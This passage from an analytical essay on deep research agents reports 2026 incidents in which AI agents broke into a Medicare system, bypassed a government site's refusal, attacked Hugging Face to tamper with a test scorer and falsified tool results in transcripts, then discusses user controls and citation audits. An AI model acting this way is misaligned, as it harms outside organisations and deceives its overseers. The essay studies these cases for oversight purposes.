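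The test file is a side effect even under the strict threshold from the parking-permit example, since somebody else would have to delete it. The incident placed a larger burden on security staff at Services Australia, who spent days, and at least one night, confirming the weakness and strengthening the system. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications minor.

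The program files are the strangest thing the agent took. They were unlikely to contain anything about medical spending, so the agent could have used them only to learn how to get at the data. Or it may have kept exploring once it was inside.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran a rapid review with five other bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In November the government released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The main public statement about the agent's motive is therefore his remark at a press conference that it had tried different techniques to get the information it wanted. This fits the idea that the agent sought access as an instrumental subgoal,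 but a politician's summary is weak evidence of how a model chose its steps.

### Hospital beds, trade figures and crime data

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. In one, a government website refused a request from an internal model working on a research task, and the model got around the refusal and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The question of whether its actions were ethical came up several times in its written reasoning, but it continued.

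The hospital-data case is better evidence than the CAPTCHA screenshots, which may show only a habit. The agent had raised the question of permission itself, so failure to notice the barrier can't explain what it did.

A second model graded the answers to the research task and marked some of them correct. If those grades fed into training, they would have reinforced the break-in along with the rest of the run, like the password guess in the bridge example. Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI, suspects that something similar lay behind the Hugging Face attack in July. Forlini quotes him explaining that a scoring program that misses the cheating "pays out anyway".

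OpenAI rated the hospital-data case as critical. It gave the same rating to a case in which a model looking up public data for a dashboard accessed and changed internal systems. Both tasks required only reading, but in each case the model did more than that.

In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, Rowan H-J (2026), an outside researcher, used traffic records to reconstruct a longer episode, counting more than 16,500 automated scans of a United Nations trade-statistics service between 13 April and 19 June. The agents got past some of the service's restrictions and also disguised their requests to avoid a filter that did not exist. Rowan H-J considers it highly likely that the agents were OpenAI's, partly because many of the network addresses also appear in activity that OpenAI has confirmed. The requests suggest tasks such as finding figures on food trade. Without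 access to the agents' reasoning, nobody can tell whether they understood that the restrictions were deliberate.

Agents can do damage while gathering data even if they don't break into a system. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times and, in the process, wrote their queries for FBI crime data into a publicly visible log. One user's access key also ended up in the log.

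### The attack on Hugging Face

In the best-documented case of the year, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on the dataset site Hugging Face in July 2026. They were taking a cybersecurity test rather than answering a research question. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes the test as a measure of maximum cyber capability. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a target program and submit a secret string, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded.

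OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a fuller explanation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' original reasoning instead of the summaries users see.

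Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in a post with the same title. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board after concluding that its task had no legitimate solution, and about 1,200 agents used the board over the following days. Within four hours of starting work on the problem, they had found a general method for producing flags without solving the tasks.

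The agents went further because they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail an agent that had obviously cheated. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing infrastructure that the group could share.

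The experiments on leaked answers did not show whether agents that read an answer key are trying to find the truth or get a high score. The behavior of these agents strongly suggests that they were trying to get a high score. They could already produce the right flags but didn't know how to get credit for them, so they investigated the scorer. An agent trying only to find the right flag would have had no reason to do that.

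Some agents ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Another passed its work to an agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The message board let an agent leave its work for the next, so a goal outlasted the run, which did not happen in the parking-permit example.

The investigators inferred these motives from what the agents wrote in their transcripts, which the agents had tried to tamper with. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false tool results. The ones the investigators saw were trials and easy to spot, and the investigators found no successful changes to the underlying transcripts in the period they studied. The agents also rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the scorer. The stated reasons are therefore fairly good evidence of the agents' motives, though a model's written reasoning can leave out things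 that influenced it.

Greenblatt notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and that almost all the data came from a single week. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps. But the investigators could not run experiments on the main model, an internal one that OpenAI had deactivated after the attack. They could read the agents' stated reasons for joining, but could not test whether the attack would still happen if they told new copies how the scorer worked.

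OpenAI later found that the agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, including customers of other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The attack lasted for days. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat had been contained (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

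### From a hacking test to a user's question

The agents' task in the test was to hack something, so attacking Hugging Face extended that task to a forbidden target. A person who asks how California's electricity use compares with last year's isn't asking for any hacking. The agents were also preoccupied with a scorer, which an ordinary run doesn't have, although a model that learned in training to look for one might still do so. A research agent also usually has no way to recruit hundreds of other agents.

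When an agent decided that the permitted route was closed, it looked for help elsewhere, including on another organisation's computers. This behaviour carries over to research agents. The Medicare agent did the same on a task about medical spending, so its case is a better guide to research agents, even though the public knows much less about its reasoning.

Both incidents are evidence of what a capable model may attempt when limits on web addresses and code are missing or fail. Neither involved a deep research product, which has such limits built in.

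### Seeking information, failing to stop, or a badly designed task

One interpretation is that the agents broke in because they expected the information to help, as the value-of-information argument predicts. The blogger thezvi interpreted an earlier OpenAI disclosure this way, calling it "early forms of instrumental convergence" in the service of an assigned task. This interpretation fits well with the Medicare agent's move from one health agency to another after a failure, and with the laboratory finding that models take forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route is closed. But nobody has reported rerunning the task with the same figures on an open page, which would be the decisive comparison.

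Another possibility is that the model is over-persistent and keeps trying without assessing whether the next attempt is worthwhile. OpenAI described the model that took the hospital data as "highly persistent", and the investigators called the main model at Hugging Face the "highly-persistent internal model". If these are the same model, much of the year's evidence concerns one unusual system that the public never used. Persistence would also explain why agents disguised requests to get past a filter that wasn't there, but a mistaken belief that the filter existed would explain it equally well.

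These two readings are partly compatible, because an agent that was persistent about obtaining hospital data still had a goal. They differ on what would make the agent stop. An agent that seeks information because it is useful should stop once it has a good answer, while an over-persistent one may continue. The agents at Hugging Face continued for days after they could produce the flags, but their mistaken belief about the scorer could explain this without over-persistence.

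The third explanation is that the people who set the tasks were at fault. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, attributed much of what happened to small operational mistakes that gave agents online access and to tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. This explains much of the Hugging Face incident. The investigators estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of the test's target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, so an honest agent would often have had to report failure.

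Poor task design explains less about the Medicare case. An agent that has to research medical spending on the internet needs internet access, so the connection was no mistake. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. A company can block access during a test, but a product that promises current information can work without live access only by relying on stored pages. Poor task design also explains why an agent had the opportunity and the pressure to break in, but not why it did so instead of answering that the data were unavailable. OpenAI seems to accept this, since the plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers alignment as well as containment, monitoring and incident response.

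### Nineteen cases and billions of runs

One well-documented case is enough to prove that an agent with a research task can break into a government system, but it can't establish how often this happens. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Dividing the 19 published cases by that number would give a nearly meaningless rate of less than one in 50 million.

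One case can involve many runs, since about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack alone. The 19 cases are also only those that OpenAI both found and published. Most date from May or June, but that may reflect where OpenAI looked. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI went back through earlier activity after the July attack. Most of those billions of runs may never have involved a closed page or a live website, in which case they offered no opportunity for a break-in.

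Rates are much higher in tests of a broader kind of misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat on its tests 12.6% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. These percentages aren't break-in rates either, because a model can cheat on a test without entering anyone else's system.

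The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for motive, preferably by independent researchers. The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour within a fixed time. Either measure would produce a more complete list of cases. To calculate how often research agents break in after a website refuses them, companies would also have to count the runs in which the agent gave up, looked elsewhere or asked for help.

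## Plans, clarifying questions and background runs in deep research products

When the agent in a deep research product asks for help, it asks the user, who may be able to choose the sources, approve a plan or interrupt the run partway. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity differ a good deal in how many of these controls they offer.

### From question to report

ChatGPT gives the user the most to decide. According to OpenAI's instructions from December 2026, the user describes the outcome they need and can list websites. A switch controls whether ChatGPT searches only those sites or searches the full web while giving them more weight. ChatGPT may then ask clarifying questions before it proposes its editable plan.

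During the run, the user can open a progress panel. Popular Science's *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research assistant* describes one that lists ChatGPT's web searches, its actions and the reasons for them. The user can interrupt to change the focus or the sources. The finished report comes with a list of sources and a history of the run, which help the user check it.

Gemini users make most of their decisions before the run. According to Google's January 2026 help page *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, they first choose the sources. Google Search is on by default, but users can turn it off and limit the research to, for example, their own Gmail and Drive. Gemini then writes a plan, which users can change by clicking "Edit plan" before they click "Start research". A report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes. Users can leave the chat, and Gemini notifies them when the report is ready.

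Claude's Research feature leaves most decisions to the model. The user turns on Research and web search, then asks a question. According to Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*, from June 2026, Claude runs searches that build on each other and determines "exactly what to investigate next". It can also search the user's Gmail, calendar and documents, and Anthropic has extended this to any application the user connects. If Claude ignores the connected documents, Anthropic recommends telling it to use them, so users control the research mainly through how they word the request.

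Much like Claude, the 2025 version of Perplexity Deep Research began researching at once, without asking anything (see the blog post *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use*). The company had promised runs of 2 to 4 minutes, but the blogger found that they took 5 to 20. In February 2026, Perplexity released an advanced version that asks clarifying questions about broad requests and accepts follow-up questions during the run (Camacho, *What's New in Advanced Deep Research*). It also shows key findings before the report is ready, so a user can notice early if the research is going in the wrong direction.

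| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying questions | Sometimes | Not described | Not described | For broad requests |
| Plan to edit before the run | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described |
| Changes during the run | Focus and sources | Not described | Not described | Follow-up questions |
| Private accounts | Supported apps, read-only | Gmail and Drive, among others | Any connected application | Not described |
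| Notification at the end | Yes | Yes | Not described | Not described |

"Not described" means that the company's help page doesn't mention the feature, and a product can have features that its help page leaves out.

### How ChatGPT's controls changed

OpenAI added several of these controls a year after it launched deep research. At the launch in February 2025, users could watch a summary of the steps in a sidebar during a run, which took 5 to 30 minutes. Users commonly complained that they couldn't change a request once the run had begun, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls*. A user who noticed a misunderstanding in the second minute might have had to wait for the wrong report.

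On 17 July 2025, OpenAI made a visual browser available for research through a separate mode called ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that the original deep research couldn't interact with websites to refine its results or reach pages that required a login. The new mode could click, filter and type, and the user could take over its browser to log in. The new mode also let the user pause the run, ask for a summary of progress, or stop it and keep the partial results. OpenAI had trained the model to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase.

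The update of 10 February 2026 let users interrupt deep research itself mid-run, limit which sites it used and choose from more connected apps. Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release note, shows that users could also create and edit a plan before the run. Gemini Deep Research had offered this since its launch in December 2024, when a Google product manager demonstrated the approval step to a reporter for Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here*.

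In June 2026, OpenAI listed connected apps among the sources that a user chooses for each run. By December, eligible apps were available automatically, leaving the user less to decide. Users still have to connect most of these apps once, but someone who connected a document store for one project may not have it in mind when asking about something else months later. Even with read-only access, the contents of these apps can shape the search queries that deep research sends to other companies.

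Since 9 September 2026, deep research has also been available in ChatGPT Work, a product that books appointments and fills out forms. OpenAI says users can steer the research there as it runs and receive the result as a document, presentation, spreadsheet or website.

### Runs while the user is away

Background execution began as a solution to dropped connections. A program that sends a question to a model normally keeps a connection open until the answer arrives, and that connection may fail during a run of many minutes. In May 2025, OpenAI gave outside developers a background mode, in which the developer adds one setting to the request and OpenAI starts the run on its own servers. The developer's program can then check periodically whether the run has finished, or ask for a stream of updates.

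OpenAI's example of background mode was a request for an extremely long story, which needs no searches or tools. Running in the background is therefore not evidence that a system is an agent. It does make interruption less useful, because a person who has closed the chat won't notice that the system is answering the wrong question, however good the progress display is.

Scheduled tasks let the system start a run when the user isn't there. ChatGPT agent could already repeat a task, such as a metrics report every Monday morning. When an incoming email starts a task in ChatGPT Work, the user has written the standing instruction, but the sender decides when the run happens and supplies some of the text the model reads. This makes it easy for a stranger to attempt a prompt injection. OpenAI says that actions requiring approval pause until the user reviews them. This protects against unwanted changes,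 but steps that need no approval run without review.

OpenAI has for some time wanted its products to start work without being prompted. In a Sequoia Capital interview about ChatGPT agent, Isa Fulford said that users then started every agent task, but that agents should in future act without being asked. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, made the same case for Pulse, a feature that sends users daily research based on their interests. "Most agents still need to be told what to do," she said, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research*.

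OpenAI introduced Dots, its always-on assistants, on 29 September 2026. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI told her that Dots are limited to read-only tools when they do background research on their own initiative. Users can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and can watch and redirect work in progress.

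OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, gives the example of a Dot that notices an unexpected increase in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. A deep research run on internet prices could involve the same searches and produce the same report, but the user would have asked for it. The Dot chose the question itself because it has a continuing responsibility to save the user money.

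In the parking-permit example, no goal outlasted the run, which was one reason to call the system a tool. The same is true of a long deep research run in the background, which ends when the report is ready. A Dot has goals that last for months, even if all its research tools are read-only. In deciding whether to call a system a tool, how long it works without the user therefore matters less than whether it has anything left to do after it answers.

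### When a clarifying question is worthwhile

The California question from OpenAI's o3 announcement is about "energy" use. The user probably means electricity, but might mean all energy, including gas and petrol. Suppose the system estimates a 70% chance that the user means electricity, and a report scores 1 if it covers the right subject and 0 if it doesn't. If the system starts at once, its expected score is 0.70. If it asks first, and the delay takes 0.05 off the score, its expected score is 0.95.

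With this penalty, asking is worthwhile whenever the system is less than 95% sure what the user means. This fits Perplexity's practice of asking only about broad requests. A system can also cover both meanings in one report, and it has no need to ask if the user would value that report at 0.95 or more.

Training may not teach a model to make this calculation well. Search-R1, for example, couldn't ask the user anything during training. A model trained this way learns to deal with uncertainty by searching more, which can't resolve an ambiguity if only the user knows the answer.

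*InteractComp* (2025) tested whether search agents ask clarifying questions when they need to. Its 210 questions leave out some detail, so that a popular wrong answer seems to fit. The agents could search the web and ask a simulated user questions. The best of 17 models answered only 13.7% of the questions correctly, while the best score was 71.5% when the researchers supplied the missing details. Accuracy also rose sharply when the researchers forced the agents to ask. The models had the ability to answer but were too confident that they already understood the question, a problem similar to the poor calibration found on BrowseComp-Plus.

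These numbers exaggerate the benefit for ordinary requests, since the researchers wrote every question to mislead an agent that didn't ask for clarification, and the simulated user always replied. A real user may leave after starting a run and return an hour later to find the system still waiting for an answer, which is a good reason for ChatGPT and Perplexity to ask their questions at the beginning.

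A system that asks a good clarifying question is still acting as an agent. It chooses the question for the same reason it chooses a search, because that step will probably improve its answer. Unlike a search, the question lets a person correct the system before it does the work.

### Do people read the plans?

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Microsoft researchers built to study how users and AI systems cooperate. It can browse the web, run code and work with files. Before it starts, it shows the user a list of steps, and the user can add, delete or rewrite steps, or ask for changes in the chat. The researchers call this co-planning. During the task, the user can take over the browser, and the system asks for approval before actions that may be hard to reverse.

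The researchers tested it on GAIA, the source of the plasmon question, with a second language model playing the user. This simulated user had extra information about each task and could comment on the plan, help when the system got stuck, and give the final answer if the system didn't produce one. Accuracy rose from 30.3% without the simulated user to 51.9% with it. The system asked for help in only 10% of tasks, and in those tasks it asked about once.

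Much of the gain of more than 20 points could have come from the simulated user supplying the final answer, which it did in 18% of tasks, rather than from joint planning. The experiment shows that a little help from someone who knows more can be very valuable. It can't show whether real people would read the plan, because the simulated user is a language model, which processes all the text it is given.

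In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 participants use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied whether participants were involved in each stage. The assistant worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But participants tended to misplace their trust when a plan merely looked plausible.

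This is a serious problem for plan approval, because language models are very good at producing plausible plans and users of deep research products usually know less about the subject than they would like. Someone who has never bought a heat pump can't easily tell that a plan for comparing them has left out noise limits.

Usage records suggest that people approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from checking every action to watching for problems, though the difference may also arise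 because people who trusted the product from the start were more likely to keep using it.

Programmers often stay at the screen and can quickly see whether the code works. Deep research users can leave during a run, and a mistake in a report on internet prices is harder to spot than a failed test. They may therefore interrupt runs much less often than programmers do. OpenAI and Google could count how often users change a plan before starting a run, but their help pages don't include these figures.

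### A plan for giving up a car

Suppose the woman who needed the parking permit asks a research agent whether to keep her car or join a car-sharing club. The agent proposes a four-line plan, and she approves it. The right-hand column shows some of the choices the plan leaves for the agent to make during the run.

| Line in the plan | Choices left to the run |
| --- | --- |
| Find the price of a resident's permit | Whether to trust an old price list or fill in the council's form, and what to do if the form rejects automated visitors |
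| Estimate a year's insurance, fuel and repairs | Whether to look through her email for last year's bills, and which websites to use for anything missing |
| Find the prices of nearby clubs | Which search terms to use, how far away counts as nearby, and whether to pursue prices that only members can see |
| Compare the costs and recommend one | How many trips to assume, and what to calculate in Python |

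The plan shows her four topics, but the agent chooses the sites, queries and code during the run, based on what it finds. If a council page mentions that permits in her area will end next spring, a good research agent will look into the new rules, even though the plan doesn't mention them. Google allows for this by giving the user control of Gemini's plan and leaving each next step to the model. Perplexity's *What is Research mode?* goes further, describing the system as refining its own plan as it learns about the subject.

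Karnofsky's tool displays the action itself and its likely consequences, while the plan displays only the purpose of actions that the system hasn't chosen yet. Approving the plan therefore arguably doesn't make the system a tool in his sense, even though it displays a proposal and a person decides whether to go ahead. When the user presses the start button, she can't know whether the permit form is a calculator or opens an application, and her approval covers both.

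Some other controls do address the difference. If the run has no tool for submitting forms, it can't open an application, whatever the plan says. OpenAI's check on requests that carry information from the conversation would apply to her address. A list of permitted sites also helps if the software enforces it, because it then removes options instead of describing aims. These limits do more than the plan to keep the run tool-like.

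OpenAI's handling of purchases comes closer to Karnofsky's tool scheme. Before a Dot pays for something, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *Release notes*. The user approves almost exactly what the system is about to do. In this respect, a Dot making a purchase is more like a tool than a research agent is, even though the purchase has a much larger effect than the research. It is sensible to ask for the user's close attention on purchases instead, but this means that the research plan doesn't give the user the kind of approval that the tool scheme requires.

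Fixing this with a more detailed plan is practical only for short tasks. If the system listed every request in advance, it couldn't respond to what it reads, and it would become a fixed workflow. Adding conditions to the list is easy for two steps, as in the earlier example with two sources. But if each step has two possible results, a plan for ten steps has to specify 1,023 separate decisions, which is more than anyone will review for a question about a car.

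### How people supervise researchers

People don't supervise human researchers at that level of detail either. A newspaper editor approves a story idea without approving each phone call, and a professor approves a thesis topic without expecting to see the student's search terms. Supervisors approve aims, check progress occasionally, and judge the result. On this view, deep research products already allow as much supervision as we accept with human researchers, and ChatGPT's progress display shows users more than most editors see.

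This comparison is a strong reply to the complaint that approving topics is inadequate oversight, but a poor defence of the claim that approval keeps the system a tool, because the student and the reporter are agents. If the system needs the kind of supervision we give a research assistant, the comparison suggests we should think of it as one.

The comparison also leaves out some of the reasons that supervising by aims works. An editor can approve a story in one sentence because the reporter already knows not to break into an office for it, and would lose her job if she did. The OpenAI agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data had an acceptable research aim, so an approver who saw only that aim would have had no reason to object.

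Universities sometimes review methods as well as aims. If a study involves human subjects, an ethics committee checks before the work begins how it will be done, including what the researchers will ask and how they will store the answers. A student who only reads published books needs no such review. Research agents could follow the same division. A run that reads public or cached pages would need approval only for its topic, but a run about to submit a form, use someone's login or send private information would need approval for that step. OpenAI's confirmations already work partly this way, but they mostly protect the user, whereas an ethics committee also protects people who never asked for the research.

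## Audits of finished research reports

After a run ends, the user can still decide what to believe. The user of Karnofsky's tool also makes that judgement, which is easy in his example because a driver can look at a proposed route and see whether it makes sense. A research report is harder to judge because it may rest on hundreds of pages that its reader has never opened.

### Whether the cited pages exist

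Unless the software copies web addresses from the record of the run, the model writes them itself and can cite a page that it never visited or that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested the addresses that ten systems from 2025 had cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may once have existed.

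By this count, two deep research products invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But nearly all of the difference comes from Gemini, which cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's deep research invented 3.5%, a lower rate than all but two of the search models, both from Anthropic. This is therefore poor evidence that longer research leads models to invent more addresses.

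Dead links are also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three search models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell from 5–16% to below 1%.

### Whether the pages support the claims

A working link can still lead to a page that has nothing to do with the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested nine search and deep research products on 303 questions. Some questions concerned public controversies, and others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model split each answer into statements and judged which of the listed sources supported each one.

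Let C be 1 when a statement cites a source and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 when the source really supports the statement. Adding over all pairs of statements and sources gives

citation accuracy = Σ(C · F) / ΣC

An answer with seven citations, four of them correct, scores 4/7, or 57%. The researchers also counted the relevant statements, cited or not, that no listed source supported.

| Product | Statements per answer | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
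| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, deep research | 142 | 79% | 13% |
| You.com, deep research | 53 | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 37 | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30 | 58% | 98% |
| Gemini, deep research | 24 | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 35 | 31% | 59% |

GPT-5's deep research did best, but its reports had about 1.4 citations per statement, or 200 in all. At 79% accuracy, roughly 40 of those citations would lead to a page that doesn't support the statement, and the reader would have to open the pages to find out which ones.

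The highest figures for unsupported statements are less trustworthy. More than half of Perplexity's citations were accurate, yet its sources supposedly supported almost none of its relevant statements. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's decisions about support also correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. About 15% of the source pages failed to load, so a statement that relied on one of them may have counted as unsupported. Gemini's accuracy is also uncertain because *DeepTRACE* reports it as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

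*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through three leading open systems on 20 research tasks. Nvidia's AI-Q gave a supporting citation for 58.7% of the claims that needed one, MS-Agent for 28.5%, and TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, for 7.1%.

All three systems divide the work among sub-agents. Some summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In AI-Q, 4% of excerpts from single pages were wrong, compared with 62% of summaries that covered several pages at once. But the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims with no support in the material the sub-agent received. In most of the others, the claim had support but its citation was missing or incomplete. A reader who follows the citation can't tell these two kinds of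 error apart, because in both cases the cited page doesn't support the claim.

TrajectoryKit's errors were mostly fabrications. Its orchestrator repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics they didn't contain. This is probably the most misleading kind of error, because a specific number with a real source looks like careful work.

A language model also did the judging here, and it matched the human label on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 58.7% and 7.1% is too large for such disagreements to explain.

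### Reports that look better than they are

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed labels for the failures, and human experts helped refine these into 14 types. Over 39% of the failures arose in writing the report, over 32% in finding and handling evidence, and the rest, under 29%, in reasoning, which includes understanding the task and planning the work.

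One important type is "strategic content fabrication", in which a system fills a report with unsupported but professional-sounding material. The word "strategic" suggests a motive, but readers can't tell from a finished report whether there was one. A model may produce such material simply because training rewarded reports that looked thorough.

The team also gave each system 100 tasks with checklists of what the report should contain. MiroFlow, an open system, met 72% of the checklist items in English, more than any other system, but only 23% of its citations were accurate. OpenAI's o3 deep research met 58% of the items, and 66% of its citations were accurate. A reader who judges reports only by coverage would choose MiroFlow's. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that a report can score well on quality while individual citations remain unverifiable.

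### What a report leaves out

Checking a report's citations does not reveal the sources that the system missed. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measures these omissions using 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. Each survey sorts its papers into a tree of categories, for a total of 3,815 papers. The researchers gave seven deep research products only the survey topics, then compared the papers the products found with those the experts had chosen for the surveys.

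The best product, o3, found 20.9% of the papers the experts had chosen, and the worst found 3.2%. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%. The newer agents found more mainly by listing more papers, including more that the experts had not chosen.

Experts would also disagree about which papers to include, so a score of 100% isn't a sensible target. The researchers don't report how many of the same papers a second expert would have found. Still, the products had an unusual advantage in 119 of 504 runs, because the agent found the survey that the researchers used as the answer and could have followed its references.

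In another test, the researchers supplied all the papers and asked language models to sort them. The experts' category trees had 4.9 levels on average, and none of the models' 70 runs averaged more than about 4. When the researchers pushed models to match that depth, the models split the papers into fragments instead of grouping them better. This is weaker evidence of failure, because there are many reasonable ways to classify a literature. On one measure of how papers are grouped, two people who sorted the same papers independently agreed with each other less than the models agreed with the experts. On a measure that also compares the chain of categories above each paper, people came much closer to the experts than the models did.

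A report can also omit one side of an argument. On the controversial questions in *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's deep research gave only one side 55% of the time, and Copilot did so 95% of the time. For some of these questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, a list of reasons is a fair answer. But a user who already holds the view in her question could receive a well-cited report that agrees with her, and checking its citations would only make her more confident.

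### The same question ten times

Scientists often check a result by repeating the work. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, ran a research agent built on an open model from Alibaba ten times on each of 20 questions. They represented each report as a list of ones and zeros, X, showing which of the sources cited in any run it contained, and scaled the list to length 1. The variation between runs is then

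V = ½ · 𝔼‖X₁ − X₂‖²

where X₁ and X₂ come from two separate runs. If two reports cite ten sources each and share six, V is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The researchers did the same for the findings in each report. For the final answer, V is simply the probability that two runs disagree.

Two runs gave different answers 62% of the time. V was also 0.62 for sources, and it was 0.83 for findings. Findings again varied more than sources in a separate experiment with a search engine designed to return the same results for the same query. Much of the variation therefore came from how the model interpreted its evidence. Randomness in the first step affected the final report more than randomness in the third, because an early difference changes what the agent looks for next.

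These figures probably overstate the variation in better systems. The agent was right only 24% of the time, and wrong answers can differ from each other. If a system were right 90% of the time on every question, its answers would differ in at most 19% of pairs of runs, because both would be right in at least 81%. The findings in its reports could still vary more than that.

The researchers reduced the variation by making the model write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format and favouring early search queries that several attempts shared. Two runs then disagreed 38% of the time, and accuracy rose to 36%. Users of commercial products can't make these changes. Even a developer who turns off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words may get different results each time the model runs on a provider's servers.

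When a question has one right answer, running the model again is a useful check, because if the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since both runs may have relied on the same mistaken page. Saving the report and its sources lets others examine it later, whereas asking the question again may produce a different report.

### What the reader sees of the run

A good account of how the system reached each claim would make checking easier, but users still commonly see summaries written by a second model instead, like those in the plasmon run. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the developer services for Claude and OpenAI's models return a short summary that can omit much of the reasoning and typically comes from a cheaper, less capable model.

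Suppose the parking-permit agent finds a price of £120 on the council's website and £150 in a newspaper, and chooses £120 because the council's page looks official. The summary "Compares permit prices" would be accurate but would omit the second price, the doubt about which price was current and the reason for the choice, all of which the reader needs to know. A summary could also hide misconduct. For example, a line about downloading hospital-bed data would have omitted the OpenAI agent's own questions about ethics.

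The full reasoning would often be too long to read, and a list of visited pages doesn't show which passage supports which claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore argues that every key claim should link to the specific evidence for it. For scholarly work, Jaradeh and Auer, in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, want a more detailed trail that connects each statement to the search query, a permanent identifier for the source and the reasoning step that justified using it. They also want the system to tell the reader when a paywall blocked a source, which would reveal some omissions that citations don't show.

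### The work of checking

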